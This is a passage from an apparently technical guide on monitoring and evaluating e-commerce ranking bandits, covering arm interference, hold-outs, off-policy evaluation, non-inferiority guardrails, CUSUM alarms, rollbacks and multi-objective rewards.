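Repeat business is harder to trace. A shopper who stops coming back has usually seen many pages and items, so the shop can't tell from her absence which ranking put her off. An A/B test that keeps each shopper in the same arm can compare how many return, but only once they have had time to. A two-week test can't measure whether someone who buys a coat each winter will be back next year.

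### When the bandit serves all the traffic

After a successful test, a team normally gives the bandit all the traffic. The team can then compare it only with the shop's past results, and the season, prices and competitors may have changed since then.

Suppose a shop switches every visitor to a click bandit at the end of December. In January, the click rate is up but margin is 25% lower. In the previous three years, margin fell by 12%, 18% and 25% between the same two months. The new fall could be entirely seasonal, or it could combine a seasonal fall of 12% with a 15% loss caused by the bandit, since $0.88\times0.85\approx0.75$. The monthly totals fit both explanations. If the shop had kept some randomly chosen visitors on the old ranking, it could have compared the two groups in the same month.

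A hotel-booking site illustrates how much a comparison helps. In *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments*, Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan (2023) studied 43 million searches from 2014 and 2015, when the site was testing its main ranking algorithm, Genesis, against others. Clicks per search under Genesis fell about 11% between the last day of one experiment and the first day of the next.

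Two other algorithms had served randomly chosen users on the same days, and their click rates hardly moved, which ruled out a general change in demand or in the site as the cause. Goli and colleagues could not have made this check if Genesis had been serving everyone.

### Experiment arms that affect each other

The drop came from the experiment itself. The site had raised Genesis's share of searches from 60% to 80%, and Genesis's performance depended on what the other algorithms were showing. Statisticians call this interference between arms, and it can make even a well-run comparison overestimate or underestimate a gain or loss.

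Many rankers use an item's past click rate for a query as an input, and companies usually compute that rate from all users, whichever arm of a test they are in. *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) explains how this biases tests at Amazon. If the new ranker moves an item up and shoppers click on it, the item's click rate rises. The old ranker uses the same rate, so it moves the item up too. The two arms become more alike, and the measured difference between them shrinks towards zero.

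The same process can hide part of a loss. Suppose that, in the four-item example, a click bandit in one arm of the test has moved exposure to $\lambda=20$, where margin is 572 per 10,000 impressions, while the old ranker, using the bandit's click records, has drifted to $\lambda=10$, where margin is 715. The test then shows a 20% loss, but the loss from the original margin of 870 is 34%.

Musgrave and colleagues tested a remedy that assigns queries, instead of users, to the arms. For example, everyone who searches for "kettle" gets the new ranker, and everyone who searches for "toaster" gets the old one. Clicks on kettles then mostly affect later searches for kettles, which are in the same arm.

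They used this design to test a change that gave new products more exposure. The ranker normally estimated a product's click rate by combining its record with a prior guess. The new version added a bonus for uncertainty, much as LinUCB does, so products with few impressions ranked higher. They tested the change once with each design:

| How Amazon assigned the arms | All purchases | Purchases of new products |
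|---|---|---|
| By user | −0.02% (not significant) | +0.48% (not significant) |
| By query | +0.66% | +2.21% |

The 95% intervals for all purchases, −0.21% to 0.17% by user and 0.28% to 1.03% by query, do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also matches the earlier prediction. Exploration helps mainly in later searches, and in the test by user both arms got that benefit. An ordinary test by user could therefore miss much of what a bandit's exploration does, good or bad.

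Assigning by query makes the results noisier, because a few queries make up much of the traffic and purchases therefore vary more per query than per user. Musgrave and colleagues reduced this noise by predicting each query's purchases from its earlier record and analysing only the difference from the prediction. Shoppers also move between the arms as they type different queries, so the design can't measure how a ranking affects their later searches for other things. This would make it a poor way to measure repeat business.

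Amazon could instead have kept separate click records for each arm. Musgrave and colleagues consider this impractical because Amazon would have to maintain several versions of the data, and each ranker would have less data to train on.

Items can also run out or change price. Goli and colleagues illustrate this with three hotels, A, B and C, each with one cheap room and one expensive room. Two users arrive one after the other. Each user considers the hotels in first, second and third place with probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/4. A user who considers a hotel books its cheap room if it is available. If the cheap room is taken, the user books the expensive one with probability 1/2. Algorithm 1 ranks the hotels A, B, C, and algorithm 2 ranks them C, B, A.

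If both users get algorithm 1, the first books the cheap room at A and the second has only a 50% chance of booking there, so bookings at A average 0.75 per user. In an A/B test, one user gets algorithm 2, which puts A last. A's cheap room is then more likely to be free for the user of algorithm 1, whose bookings at A average 0.94. Across all three hotels, users of algorithm 1 average 1.56 bookings in the test, but they would average only 1.42 if everyone got algorithm 1.

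Hotel B causes no such error, because both algorithms put it in second place. Goli and colleagues base their correction on this, measuring how far each hotel's position under Genesis is from its average position across all the algorithms in an experiment. When Genesis's share rose to 80%, the click rate under Genesis fell by about 7% among hotels with small differences and by about 44% among the rest.

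They then trained neural networks on past experiments to predict how often each hotel would appear, get clicks and get bookings. Setting the differences in position to zero gives an estimate of what would happen if Genesis served everyone.

| Genesis's share of searches | Clicks per search, test result | Clicks per search, corrected | Bookings per search, test result | Bookings per search, corrected |
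|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.531 | 0.461 | 0.0257 | 0.0198 |
| 80% | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.0228 | 0.0210 |

At a 60% share, the test overstated clicks by 15% and bookings, which are closer to revenue, by 30%. A team that had corrected its click figures could therefore still have been badly wrong about sales.

The site never gave Genesis all the traffic, so these corrected figures can't be checked directly, but two results give them some support. In an earlier experiment where Genesis had a 90% share, the prediction was very close to the observed click rate. The networks were also not trained on data from the 80% experiment, and their click prediction for it was within 4% of the test result.

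The correction accounts for changes in stock and prices. Assigning by query would not fully prevent these changes, because two queries can lead to the same hotel. But the correction needs many past experiments with the same algorithm. A shop launching its first bandit has none, and a bandit that keeps learning may not be the same algorithm from one experiment to the next. Goli and colleagues point out that interference can push the estimate in either direction, so a team can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

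### A bug that raised revenue at Bing

Trusting revenue over clicks can also mislead a team, because revenue can rise when results get worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a great success by these measures.

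When Bing showed bad results, users who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. Users also clicked on advertisements more, because the advertisements looked more useful beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors. They do not report how many users Bing would have lost, so the long-term harm is an inference, though a reasonable one. Similarly, Uber Eats customers used the search tab more when the home page suited them less.

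To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Queries per session are hard to interpret because a rise may mean people are struggling to find an answer, while a fall may mean they are finding it sooner or giving up. Sessions per user are clearer because satisfied people come back more often, and Kohavi and colleagues made this measure a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They also advise against judging a search or advertising experiment by revenue per user unless other measures limit how the team may raise it.

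The number of users matters most in the long run, but an A/B test can't measure it, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each arm. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better experience will eventually bring more people to the site.

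## Monitoring the objectives outside the reward

A team that keeps clicks as the reward can still measure the bandit's effect on margin if it logs margin and keeps some visitors on the old ranking for comparison. The mix of items shown changes before the effect on orders and returns becomes clear.

### What to log

For each impression, the team needs the context, the ranking, the probability with which the policy chose it, and everything the shopper did afterwards. In the one-slot shop with items A to D, an entry might look like this:

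| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Query "kettle", returning shopper, phone |
| Group and policy version | Bandit, 12 March 09:00 |
| Candidates | A, B, C, D |
| Shown | D |
| Probability | 0.37 |
| Price and cost at that moment | 20 and 18 |
| Outcomes | Click 09:14, order 09:20, return 2 April |

The price and cost have to be the ones that applied at the time. If the team looks them up later in the catalogue, a supplier's price rise in May will change the margin it calculates for March. The team should add returns to the same entry when they arrive. Comparisons should use impressions of the same age, because last week's orders look more profitable than last month's until the returns come in.

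The team also has to decide which page led to an order. Besides the two crediting rules in their live test, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues describe estimating each search's share of the credit from data. The choice of rule can affect which ranking looks profitable, so it is safer to log the whole sequence of pages and try more than one rule. Sessions without an order belong in the log too, because Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues warn that data from purchasing sessions alone under-represent luxury shopping, where purchases are rare.

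### Exposure checks against a hold-out

A hold-out is a randomly chosen share of visitors who keep seeing the old ranking after the bandit takes over for the rest. The earliest useful comparison between the two groups requires no click data, only the average price and margin of the items in the top positions, their condition, and how exposure is divided among sellers.

These figures are far less noisy than sales, because every impression has a price but only about one in a hundred leads to an order. In the four-item example, detecting a 5% change in the average displayed price takes about 1,000 impressions per group, compared with 790,000 for a 5% change in margin. By the time the bandit reaches $\lambda=10$, the average displayed price has already fallen from 40 to about 35.

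A change in prices alone does not mean the shop is losing money. At Mercari, expensive items gained exposure while purchases fell. A more informative check assigns each item its past margin per impression and averages this over the items shown. In the example, this measure needs about 2,200 impressions per group to detect a 5% change. Because it relies on old figures, it would not detect that an item sells badly to the new audience the bandit shows it to.

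*MERIT* (2025) describes an exposure check from a two-week test in July 2022 on the Chinese travel site Fliggy. The new ranking was meant to favour hotels with better merchant-quality scores. Conversion rose by 1.50% and sales by 0.97%. The test also tracked the average merchant-quality score of the hotels shown, which rose by 3.02%, and how often hotels at each quality level appeared in several large cities. A shop could report the same breakdown by margin level.

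A hold-out costs money whenever the new ranking is the better one. If the bandit raises margin by 5%, keeping 5% of visitors on the old ranking gives up about 0.25% of total margin. A small hold-out also slows every comparison, because a test that needs 2 million impressions with equal groups needs about 10.5 million when one group gets 5% of the traffic.

The old ranking should not learn from clicks in the bandit's group, because sharing click records makes the two groups more alike. It can then learn only from old records or the few clicks the hold-out produces. Over a year or two, this alone may make the hold-out worse, and the bandit will then look better than it is.

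### Funnel checks

If margin per impression falls, the next job is to find the step at which the shop loses it. Margin per impression is the product of three rates, and comparing each one with the hold-out shows where the change occurs. At $\lambda=10$ the four-item shop would see this:

| Step | Hold-out | Bandit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per impression | 0.138 | 0.147 | +7% |
| Orders per click | 0.078 | 0.072 | −8% |
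| Margin per order | 8.09 | 6.76 | −17% |
| Margin per impression | 0.087 | 0.071 | −18% |

The number of orders has hardly changed, since the changes in the first two rows almost cancel out. The loss comes from which items people buy, so working on product pages or the checkout would not help. At Mercari, the same kind of check located the loss between liking an item and starting to buy it.

The later steps need careful reading because random assignment makes the two groups of visitors alike, but not the two groups of clickers. If the bandit gets 100 more clicks than the hold-out's 1,375 but the same number of orders, its orders per click are 7% lower. The team should therefore judge harm by orders and margin per visitor, and use the steps in between only to find the cause.

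*Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) measured clicks, basket additions and orders in a twelve-day test with about 1.8 million impressions of a recommendation block per group. It compared rankers trained on each action with a baseline that sorted products by similarity. The ranker trained on clicks did not significantly increase basket additions, orders or GMV. The ranker trained on orders did best for the business, but it lowered clicks by a small but significant amount, so a strict guardrail on clicks would have ruled it out.

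### Off-policy evaluation of margin

A hold-out compares the bandit with a single alternative. Off-policy evaluation uses the log to estimate what other policies would have earned, without showing them to anyone. The basic method, inverse propensity scoring, counts each logged outcome more heavily if the policy under evaluation, $\pi$, would have made that choice more often than the policy that actually made it, $\pi_0$. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, gives the formula for a general reward. With the margin $m_i$ of impression $i$ in its place, it becomes

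$$\hat M(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the log contains 10,000 impressions, split equally among the items, and the team wants to estimate what it would earn by showing only D. D had 2,500 impressions and earned 45. The new policy would show D four times as often, so each of D's impressions gets a weight of 4 and all the others get a weight of 0. The estimate is 4 × 45 = 180, which is correct.

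The formula works for any outcome recorded in the log, so a team that trained its bandit on clicks can evaluate the same policies on margin afterwards. It can also use the bandit's log to estimate what the old ranking would be earning now. The precision of that estimate depends on how far the bandit has moved from the old ranking. The table shows how many impressions of a real hold-out would give the same precision as a million impressions from the bandit's log.

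| Bandit's position | Equivalent hold-out impressions |
|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 720,000 |
| λ = 20 | 470,000 |
| λ = 50 | 78,000 |
| λ = 100 | 2,000 |

At $\lambda=100$, item A gets about 3 of every 10,000 impressions, so each of those impressions has a weight of nearly 800. A million impressions produce about three orders for A, and one order more or less changes the whole estimate by about 13%. The log can therefore replace a hold-out early on, but not after the bandit has settled.

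A little permanent exploration helps a lot. If the shop at $\lambda=100$ picks an item at random for 4% of impressions, the same million impressions are worth about 47,000 instead of 2,000, and clicks fall by less than 1%. The small share of traffic that Pinterest gives random settings could serve the same purpose.

### Recovering the probabilities

The formula requires $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ for each logged choice. Epsilon-greedy provides it directly. LinUCB always takes the item with the highest score, so the probability is 1 for that item and 0 for the rest, and the log has no outcomes for any other choice in the same situation.

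Thompson sampling chooses items at random, but it never calculates the probability of choosing each one. Jeunen reports that a team at Netflix considered this the method's main drawback. The team used offline replay instead, which wastes much more data.

To calculate the probability, take each value $r$ that item 1 could draw and multiply its density by the chance that every other item draws less. Adding this up over all values gives

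$$\pi(a_1\mid x)=\int f_1(r)\prod_{j\ge 2}F_j(r)\,dr$$

where $f_1$ is the density of item 1's draws and $F_j(r)$ is the chance that item $j$ draws less than $r$. For example, let item 1 have had one impression and one click, and let item 2 be new. Under the usual starting assumption, item 1's density is $2r$ and item 2's chance of drawing less than $r$ is simply $r$. The integral of $2r^2$ from 0 to 1 is 2/3, so the log should record 2/3 when the bandit shows item 1 and 1/3 when it shows item 2.

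Jeunen derives exact expressions for the two most common cases. With normal distributions, the integral becomes a standard function that statistical software can evaluate. With beta distributions, it becomes a finite sum, but each additional item multiplies the number of terms by its counter. Four items with 100 clicks each need about a million terms, and ten need about $10^{18}$. At that size, it is easier to evaluate the integral numerically, since it has only one variable.

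There is still little evidence that this works in practice. Jeunen tested the normal case in a simulation with ten actions, where the estimates converged on the true value as the data grew from 100 to a million records. The expressions also cover only the choice of a single winner. The probability of a whole page is the probability that all the draws fall in a particular order, which is harder to calculate.

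### Pages the log does not contain

Whole pages cause a more basic problem. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) points out that each ordering is a separate action. Even if all 236 billion pages from the earlier example had been equally likely to be shown, the log would hardly ever contain the page in question, and a single match would carry a weight of 236 billion.

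If $\pi_0$ never shows a page that $\pi$ would show, the formula counts that page as earning nothing. The estimate is then usually too low, and the result includes no warning of this.

Click models avoid this by breaking the page into items. Under the position-based model, a page's margin is calculated by multiplying the chance that a shopper looks at each place by what the item there earns from a shopper who looks, then adding up the results. The team then needs data on each item rather than each page, but it has to assume that an item's earnings don't depend on its neighbours. That assumption failed at Uber Eats, where a page full of expensive restaurants did much worse than expected from the restaurants' individual results.

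Rarely shown items cause errors in the other direction. Among thousands of items, some will have sold on their only impression by luck, and a search for the best page will pick exactly those. Cief and colleagues replace each item's estimate with a lower confidence bound. For click rates, one version is

$$L(a)=\frac{n_{a,+}}{n_a}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n_a}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of impressions, $n_{a,+}$ the number of clicks, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the true rate is lower. With $\delta=0.05$, an item with one click from one impression gets a bound below zero, while an item with 500 clicks from 1,000 gets 0.46. On four public data sets, rankings chosen this way beat those chosen by inverse propensity scoring or by plain estimates. The experiments concerned clicks. Bounds for margin would be wider, because margin varies more.

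### Guardrails and non-inferiority

Before the bandit takes over most of the traffic, the team has to decide whether its effect on margin is acceptable. An ordinary test assumes no change until the data show one. A non-inferiority test reverses this. The team names the largest loss it would accept, $\varepsilon$, and assumes that the loss is at least that large until the data rule it out:

$$H_0:\ \Delta\le-\varepsilon\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \Delta>-\varepsilon$$

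Here $\Delta$ is the true change in margin. The bandit passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies above $-\varepsilon$. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the earlier sample-size rule applies with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$ and about 12.4 in place of 16. In the four-item example, a 2% loss is 0.00174 per impression, so each group needs about 3.8 million impressions. At that size the bandit passes if measured margin is no more than about 0.7% below the hold-out. A bandit that leaves margin unchanged passes 80% of the time, one that loses 1% passes about a third of the time, and one that loses 2% passes 5% of the time. With only 40,000 impressions per group, measured margin would have to *rise* by about 11% for the test to rule out a 2% loss.

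The last of these probabilities does not guarantee that 95% of the changes that pass are safe, because that share also depends on how many of the tested changes are harmful. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 new click bandits would lower margin by 2% and the other 100 are harmless. Then 45 harmful and 80 harmless ones pass, so 36% of the bandits that go live are harmful. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) therefore evaluates its selection rules by the share of selected options that break the guardrail, with a target of less than 5%. One of its rules, ESGuard, can also select nothing when the evidence is too weak.

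Small losses can also add up. If ten successive releases each lower margin by 1%, the total loss is almost 10%, even though each release had a fair chance of passing. A hold-out that stays on the original ranking throughout will show this total loss, which can't be seen by comparing each release only with the previous one.

### Several guardrails at once

A shop may want to protect orders, returns and the exposure of small sellers as well as margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that the music service Spotify uses. Spotify's system recommends releasing a change only if

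- at least one success metric has improved significantly,
- every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test,
- no metric of any kind has become significantly worse, and
- no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as the check that the groups have the intended sizes.

Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrail tests don't need to become stricter as more are added, although statisticians usually make that correction when they run many tests. If margin has really fallen by 2%, the change can go live only if the margin test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding a guardrail for returns cannot make that more likely. Only the success metrics need stricter tests, because any one of them is enough to satisfy the first condition.

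Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, also makes the weaker argument that if a success metric has truly improved, releasing the change is correct even when a guardrail passed by mistake. That does not hold for a click bandit, because its clicks can truly rise while margin falls. In that case, the 5% limit on the margin test protects the shop.

The main drawback of using many guardrails is that good changes are more likely to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. To keep 80% power for the whole decision, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed 20% chance of failure equally among the $G$ guardrails and the success test, so each test needs a power of $1-0.2/(G+1)$. With four guardrails, the median in 1,296 Spotify experiments that Schultzberg analysed, each test needs 96% power.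 The margin test in the example would then need 7.2 million impressions per group instead of 3.8 million.

In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the rule approved a good change 26% of the time without any correction and 86% of the time with the full correction.

The condition that nothing may become significantly worse protects against a careless choice of $\varepsilon$. With 28 million impressions per group, the standard error for margin is about 0.3%, so a true loss of 1% would usually pass a 2% guardrail but still be clearly detectable. Under Spotify's rule, that loss would stop the release.

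### Setting thresholds and passing cases to people

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, uses guardrails to send doubtful cases to people. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the company's system flags an experiment if

- a metric falls by more than a threshold $t$,
- the standard error is not below a set fraction of $t$, such as $0.8t$, or
- an especially sensitive metric, such as revenue, shows any statistically significant fall.

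The second condition prevents a team from passing by running a test too short to show anything. With $t$ at 2%, the standard error for margin in the four-item example would have to be below 1.6%, which takes about 970,000 impressions per group. That is a quarter of what the non-inferiority test needs, so the protection is weaker. The first condition would miss a true loss of exactly 2% half the time and flag a harmless change about one time in ten.

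Such error rates are more tolerable when a flag leads to a discussion. Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five after the affected teams reviewed them. The threshold is higher for experiments that cover fewer users, so that small experiments do not have to run much longer than large ones. This also makes business sense, because a 4% loss on a quarter of the traffic is about as large overall as a 1% loss on all of it.

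### Watching all the time

A bandit keeps changing after it has passed its tests, so someone has to keep monitoring it. Repeating an ordinary test every day is unsound because the false-alarm rate rises with each look at the data. A test designed for a 5% rate has a rate of about 19% after ten looks.

One solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often the team looks. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it by the condition

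$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\theta\in[L_t,U_t]\ \text{for all } t\ge 1\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

With 95% probability, every interval in this series has to contain the true value $\theta$, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has to meet that standard only at one planned time. The team can therefore act on the first day the interval for the change in margin lies entirely below zero, whenever that is.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) constructs such sequences from the logs of bandits that keep learning, so a team can monitor the estimated margin of both the current policy and an alternative. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) reports that in experiments its intervals were not much wider than those of methods valid only at a single time. The version in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* requires outcomes between 0 and 1, so a shop has to rescale margin using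 its largest possible gain and loss. One very expensive item can then make the intervals much wider for everything else.

Spotify almost always uses group sequential tests instead because, according to Schultzberg, they detect more when data arrive in batches, such as once a day. These tests fix a total false-alarm rate in advance and use part of it at each look. They suit an experiment with an end date better than a bandit that may run for years.

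For a bandit without an end date, a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a simple alternative from factory quality control. Let $z_t$ be the difference in margin between the bandit and the hold-out on day $t$, divided by its standard error. The chart starts at $S_0=0$ and follows

$$S_t=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}-z_t-0.5\bigr)$$

The sum $S_t$ rises on days when the bandit trails the hold-out by more than half a standard error and falls on other days. If the daily figures are independent and roughly normal, a false alarm at $S_t>5$ occurs about once in 930 days. With a million impressions a day and a 5% hold-out, one standard error in the four-item shop is about 5% of margin. A lasting 5% loss then sets off the alarm after about ten days, and the 18% loss at $\lambda=10$ sets it off after two or three.

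More charts produce more false alarms. A team that watches 20 independent outcomes this way should expect a false alarm about every 47 days. The risk of wrongly aborting an experiment also grows with the number of metrics that can stop it. Guardrails need no correction when all of them must pass, but if any one of eight metrics can stop the experiment, testing each at the 5% level will stop a harmless experiment about 34% of the time. Schultzberg therefore advises correcting across all metrics when deciding whether to abort.

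### Freezing and rolling back

Airbnb also shuts down harmful changes automatically. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes a system called Safe Deploys, which exposes a change to users in stages and stops it if a metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. The system covers only the first 24 hours, after which slower and more complete reports take over. A year after it became the default, teams were using it for over 85% of new experiments, and it had helped prevent dozens of incidents. The designers had to reduce false alarms, because each one could force a team to restart its experiment.

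This would catch a broken page but probably not the harm from a click bandit. The bandit may take days to move exposure, and even the 18% loss at $\lambda=10$ is below the limit. The team should also write down a slower rule before launch, when nobody has a result to defend.

The rule has two main responses to choose from. Freezing stops the learning but keeps the current policy. In the example, freezing at $\lambda=10$ would hold the loss at 18% instead of letting it grow to 79%. Rolling back restores the last policy that passed its guardrails and so ends the loss, at the cost of whatever the bandit had gained. For the four-item shop, a sensible rule might be:

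| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Past margin of the items on show is 5% below the hold-out for two days | Freeze and run the funnel check |
| CUSUM for actual margin exceeds 5 | Roll back |
| Margin falls by over 20% in a day, with strong statistical evidence | Roll back automatically |
| Margin after returns fails its monthly non-inferiority test | Freeze, and send to a named manager |

The thresholds are illustrative. The earlier, less direct signal triggers the milder response, so that a false alarm means losing only a few days of learning. A frozen policy should keep sampling at random with the same probabilities, because the team needs fresh data on the demoted items to find out what went wrong.

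Rolling back requires a saved copy of the old policy and of the click records it used. It doesn't fix the cause, so if the team restarts the bandit with the same reward and items, the bandit will learn the same preferences again.

### Outcomes nobody logged

All of these checks work only for outcomes that someone thought of in advance. A shop that monitors margin but not returns would have approved the red dress in the earlier example, and its CUSUM would have stayed at zero for the whole month. Outcomes outside the shop's records are even harder to monitor, such as sellers listing their best items elsewhere because the bandit has stopped showing them.

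Storing raw data instead of only finished metrics reduces the risk. A team that has kept every price, cost and ranking can define a new metric next year and calculate it for this year. But if the team never recorded complaints about late deliveries, it can't later determine which ranking caused them.

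## Combining several objectives in one reward

Guardrails and rollbacks limit the damage from a click bandit but leave its reward unchanged. The alternative is to include margin in the reward, usually by scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), recommender systems commonly measure each objective with one signal and take a weighted average of the signals, and the choice of weights is key to a platform's success.

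### One weight and four items

In the one-slot shop with items A to D, the simplest combined reward is

$$s(a)=r(a)+w\,m(a)$$

where $r(a)$ is the click rate, $m(a)$ is the margin per impression, and $w$ is the number of clicks that one unit of margin is worth. The bandit settles on the item with the highest $s$:

| Weight $w$ | Item shown | Clicks per 10,000 | Margin per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
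| Below 0.588 | D | 1,800 | 180 |
| 0.588 to 0.667 | B | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Above 0.667 | A | 1,000 | 1,500 |

B gets 0.06 fewer clicks per impression than D and earns 0.102 more margin, so the two tie at $w=0.06/0.102$, or about 0.588. C never wins, because it beats B only when $w$ is below 0.5 and beats D only when $w$ is above 0.714.

A team that tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 would see no effect and might conclude that the weight doesn't matter. But moving from 0.58 to 0.60 would cut clicks by a third and raise margin from 180 to 1,200.

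The bandit also learns slowly when two items have nearly equal scores. At $w=0.60$, B's score is 0.0012 above D's, and each item would need about 580,000 impressions before that gap was as large as one standard error. Until then, the bandit's choice between them depends largely on noise, even though their margins differ almost sevenfold.

The jumps are smaller when all four items appear on the same page. As $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.714, the order changes six times, from D, C, B, A to A, B, C, D, and each change swaps two adjacent items. With the viewing probabilities used earlier (1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3), the largest swap adds about 410 of margin per 10,000 page views, compared with 1,020 for the largest jump in a single slot. Across thousands of queries, each with its own switching points, the totals change even more smoothly.

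### Pareto-optimal policies

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If the shop must always show the same item, all four choices are Pareto-optimal, because every item with more clicks has less margin.

C loses this status once the shop can choose at random. Showing B half the time and D half the time gets 0.15 clicks per impression, the same as C, and earns 0.069 of margin instead of 0.060. Showing D slightly more than half the time, and B the rest, gets both more clicks and more margin than C.

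On a graph of clicks against margin, the mixtures of two items form the straight line between them. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the lines from A to B and from B to D, and C lies below the second line. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at one of the corners A, B or D. At $w=0.588$, every mixture of B and D has the same score. A shop that wants 1,500 clicks and as much margin as possible needs the even mixture of B and D, and no value of $w$ will reliably produce it. A minimum level for clicks would, as the section on minimum levels explains.

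### A separate model for each objective

Amazon uses a weighted sum to lay out its search pages. *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit whose arms are page templates. Each template is a permitted way of mixing search results with themed blocks such as "Trending Now". The bandit's inputs describe the search (device, product category, how specific the query is), the customer (such as membership) and the content of the page.

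The bandit has three objectives: revenue, whether the shopper stays on the page, and a satisfaction score based on how well the items match a brand named in the query. A separate Bayesian model predicts each one. For every template, the bandit draws one prediction from each model, as in Thompson sampling, and adds the draws using fixed weights. It shows the template with the highest total. The models update daily on half of the latest day's data. Because the weights are applied only after the models make their predictions, a team using this design can change the weights without retraining the models.

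Lahiri and colleagues give no regret bound. In a month-long worldwide A/B test, their preferred version raised revenue by 0.05%, expected long-term revenue by 0.005% and the match with brands by 1.86% over a control without the satisfaction score. Another version, which weighted parts of the page by click rates instead of their estimated effect on later spending, raised revenue by 0.04% but lowered long-term revenue by 0.001%. Lahiri and colleagues report all the changes in revenue as statistically significant. Both new versions also had input features that the control lacked, so the test does not isolate the effect of adding an objective.

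### Weighted gains over a baseline

Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, adds up changes from a baseline instead of raw outcomes. Users pay to enter contests, and the bandit chooses how large to make the contests in four groups. Each group can be larger than usual, normal or smaller, which gives 81 arms. The baseline arm leaves all four groups as they are. Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, define the reward as

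$$R(a)=0.5\,\Delta Y_1(a)+0.5\,\Delta Y_2(a)+1.0\,\Delta Y_3(a)$$

where $\Delta Y_k(a)$ is the uplift, meaning the outcome under arm $a$ minus the outcome under the baseline. The three outcomes are short-term engagement, an early indicator of retention, and revenue.

The inputs describe the match and the user, including recent transactions and the predicted risk of leaving. To update, the system repeatedly resamples users who got each arm and users who got the baseline to estimate the uplift and its confidence interval. If the uplift for a narrow group of users is not statistically significant, the system uses the estimate for the broader group that contains it. The bandit then picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

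Within one context, subtracting the same baseline from every arm doesn't change which arm is best, but it improves the estimates, because an arm gets no credit for being shown to people who spend a lot anyway. The method also needs continuing data on the baseline, so it has a built-in comparison group. If a team looked at each objective's uplift separately, it could also see losses that are outweighed in the sum by gains in other objectives.

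Revenue rose by 0.42% in a test with 6 million users (p = 0.041) and by 0.51% after the company extended the system to everyone (p = 0.034). The number of daily users rose by 0.05% and 0.1%, but neither increase was significant. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that engagement was at least as good as before, but a non-significant result can't show this without a non-inferiority test. They don't prove a regret bound, and the system changes which contests exist rather than the order in which they appear.

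### The generalised Gini index

A fixed weight on margin stays the same whether margin is healthy or close to zero. The generalised Gini index gives the most weight to whichever objective is doing worst. For average rewards $z_1,\dots,z_D$, it is

$$G(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\,z_{(i)},\qquad z_{(1)}\le\dots\le z_{(D)},\qquad w_1\ge\dots\ge w_D\ge 0$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest reward.

Suppose the shop measures clicks and margin relative to their levels under equal exposure and adds them into an index with weights of 1 and 1/4. B gets 0.87 times the equal-exposure clicks and 1.38 times the margin, so its index is $0.87+1.38/4=1.22$. The best policy shows B 69% of the time and D 31%. It gets 1.01 times the equal-exposure level of both, for an index of 1.26. No single item beats equal exposure on both clicks and margin.

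The bandit has to apply the index to average rewards. D's own index is only 0.53, so a bandit that computed the index for each item and chose the highest would always show B and never find the mixture.

*Multi-objective Bandits* (2017) presents a gradient-descent learning method and proves that, with high probability, its regret shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds for any reward distributions. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020), in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3*, describe how Spotify researchers extended the idea to contextual bandits for music recommendation. Their bandit starts with equal probabilities for all recommendations. In each round, it estimates every objective from the features by ridge regression, draws a recommendation from its current probabilities, observes the user's response and updates the model. *Systems and methods for selecting content*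 (2023), a patent for a similar system, covers conflicting objectives, such as listener engagement and promoting particular tracks.

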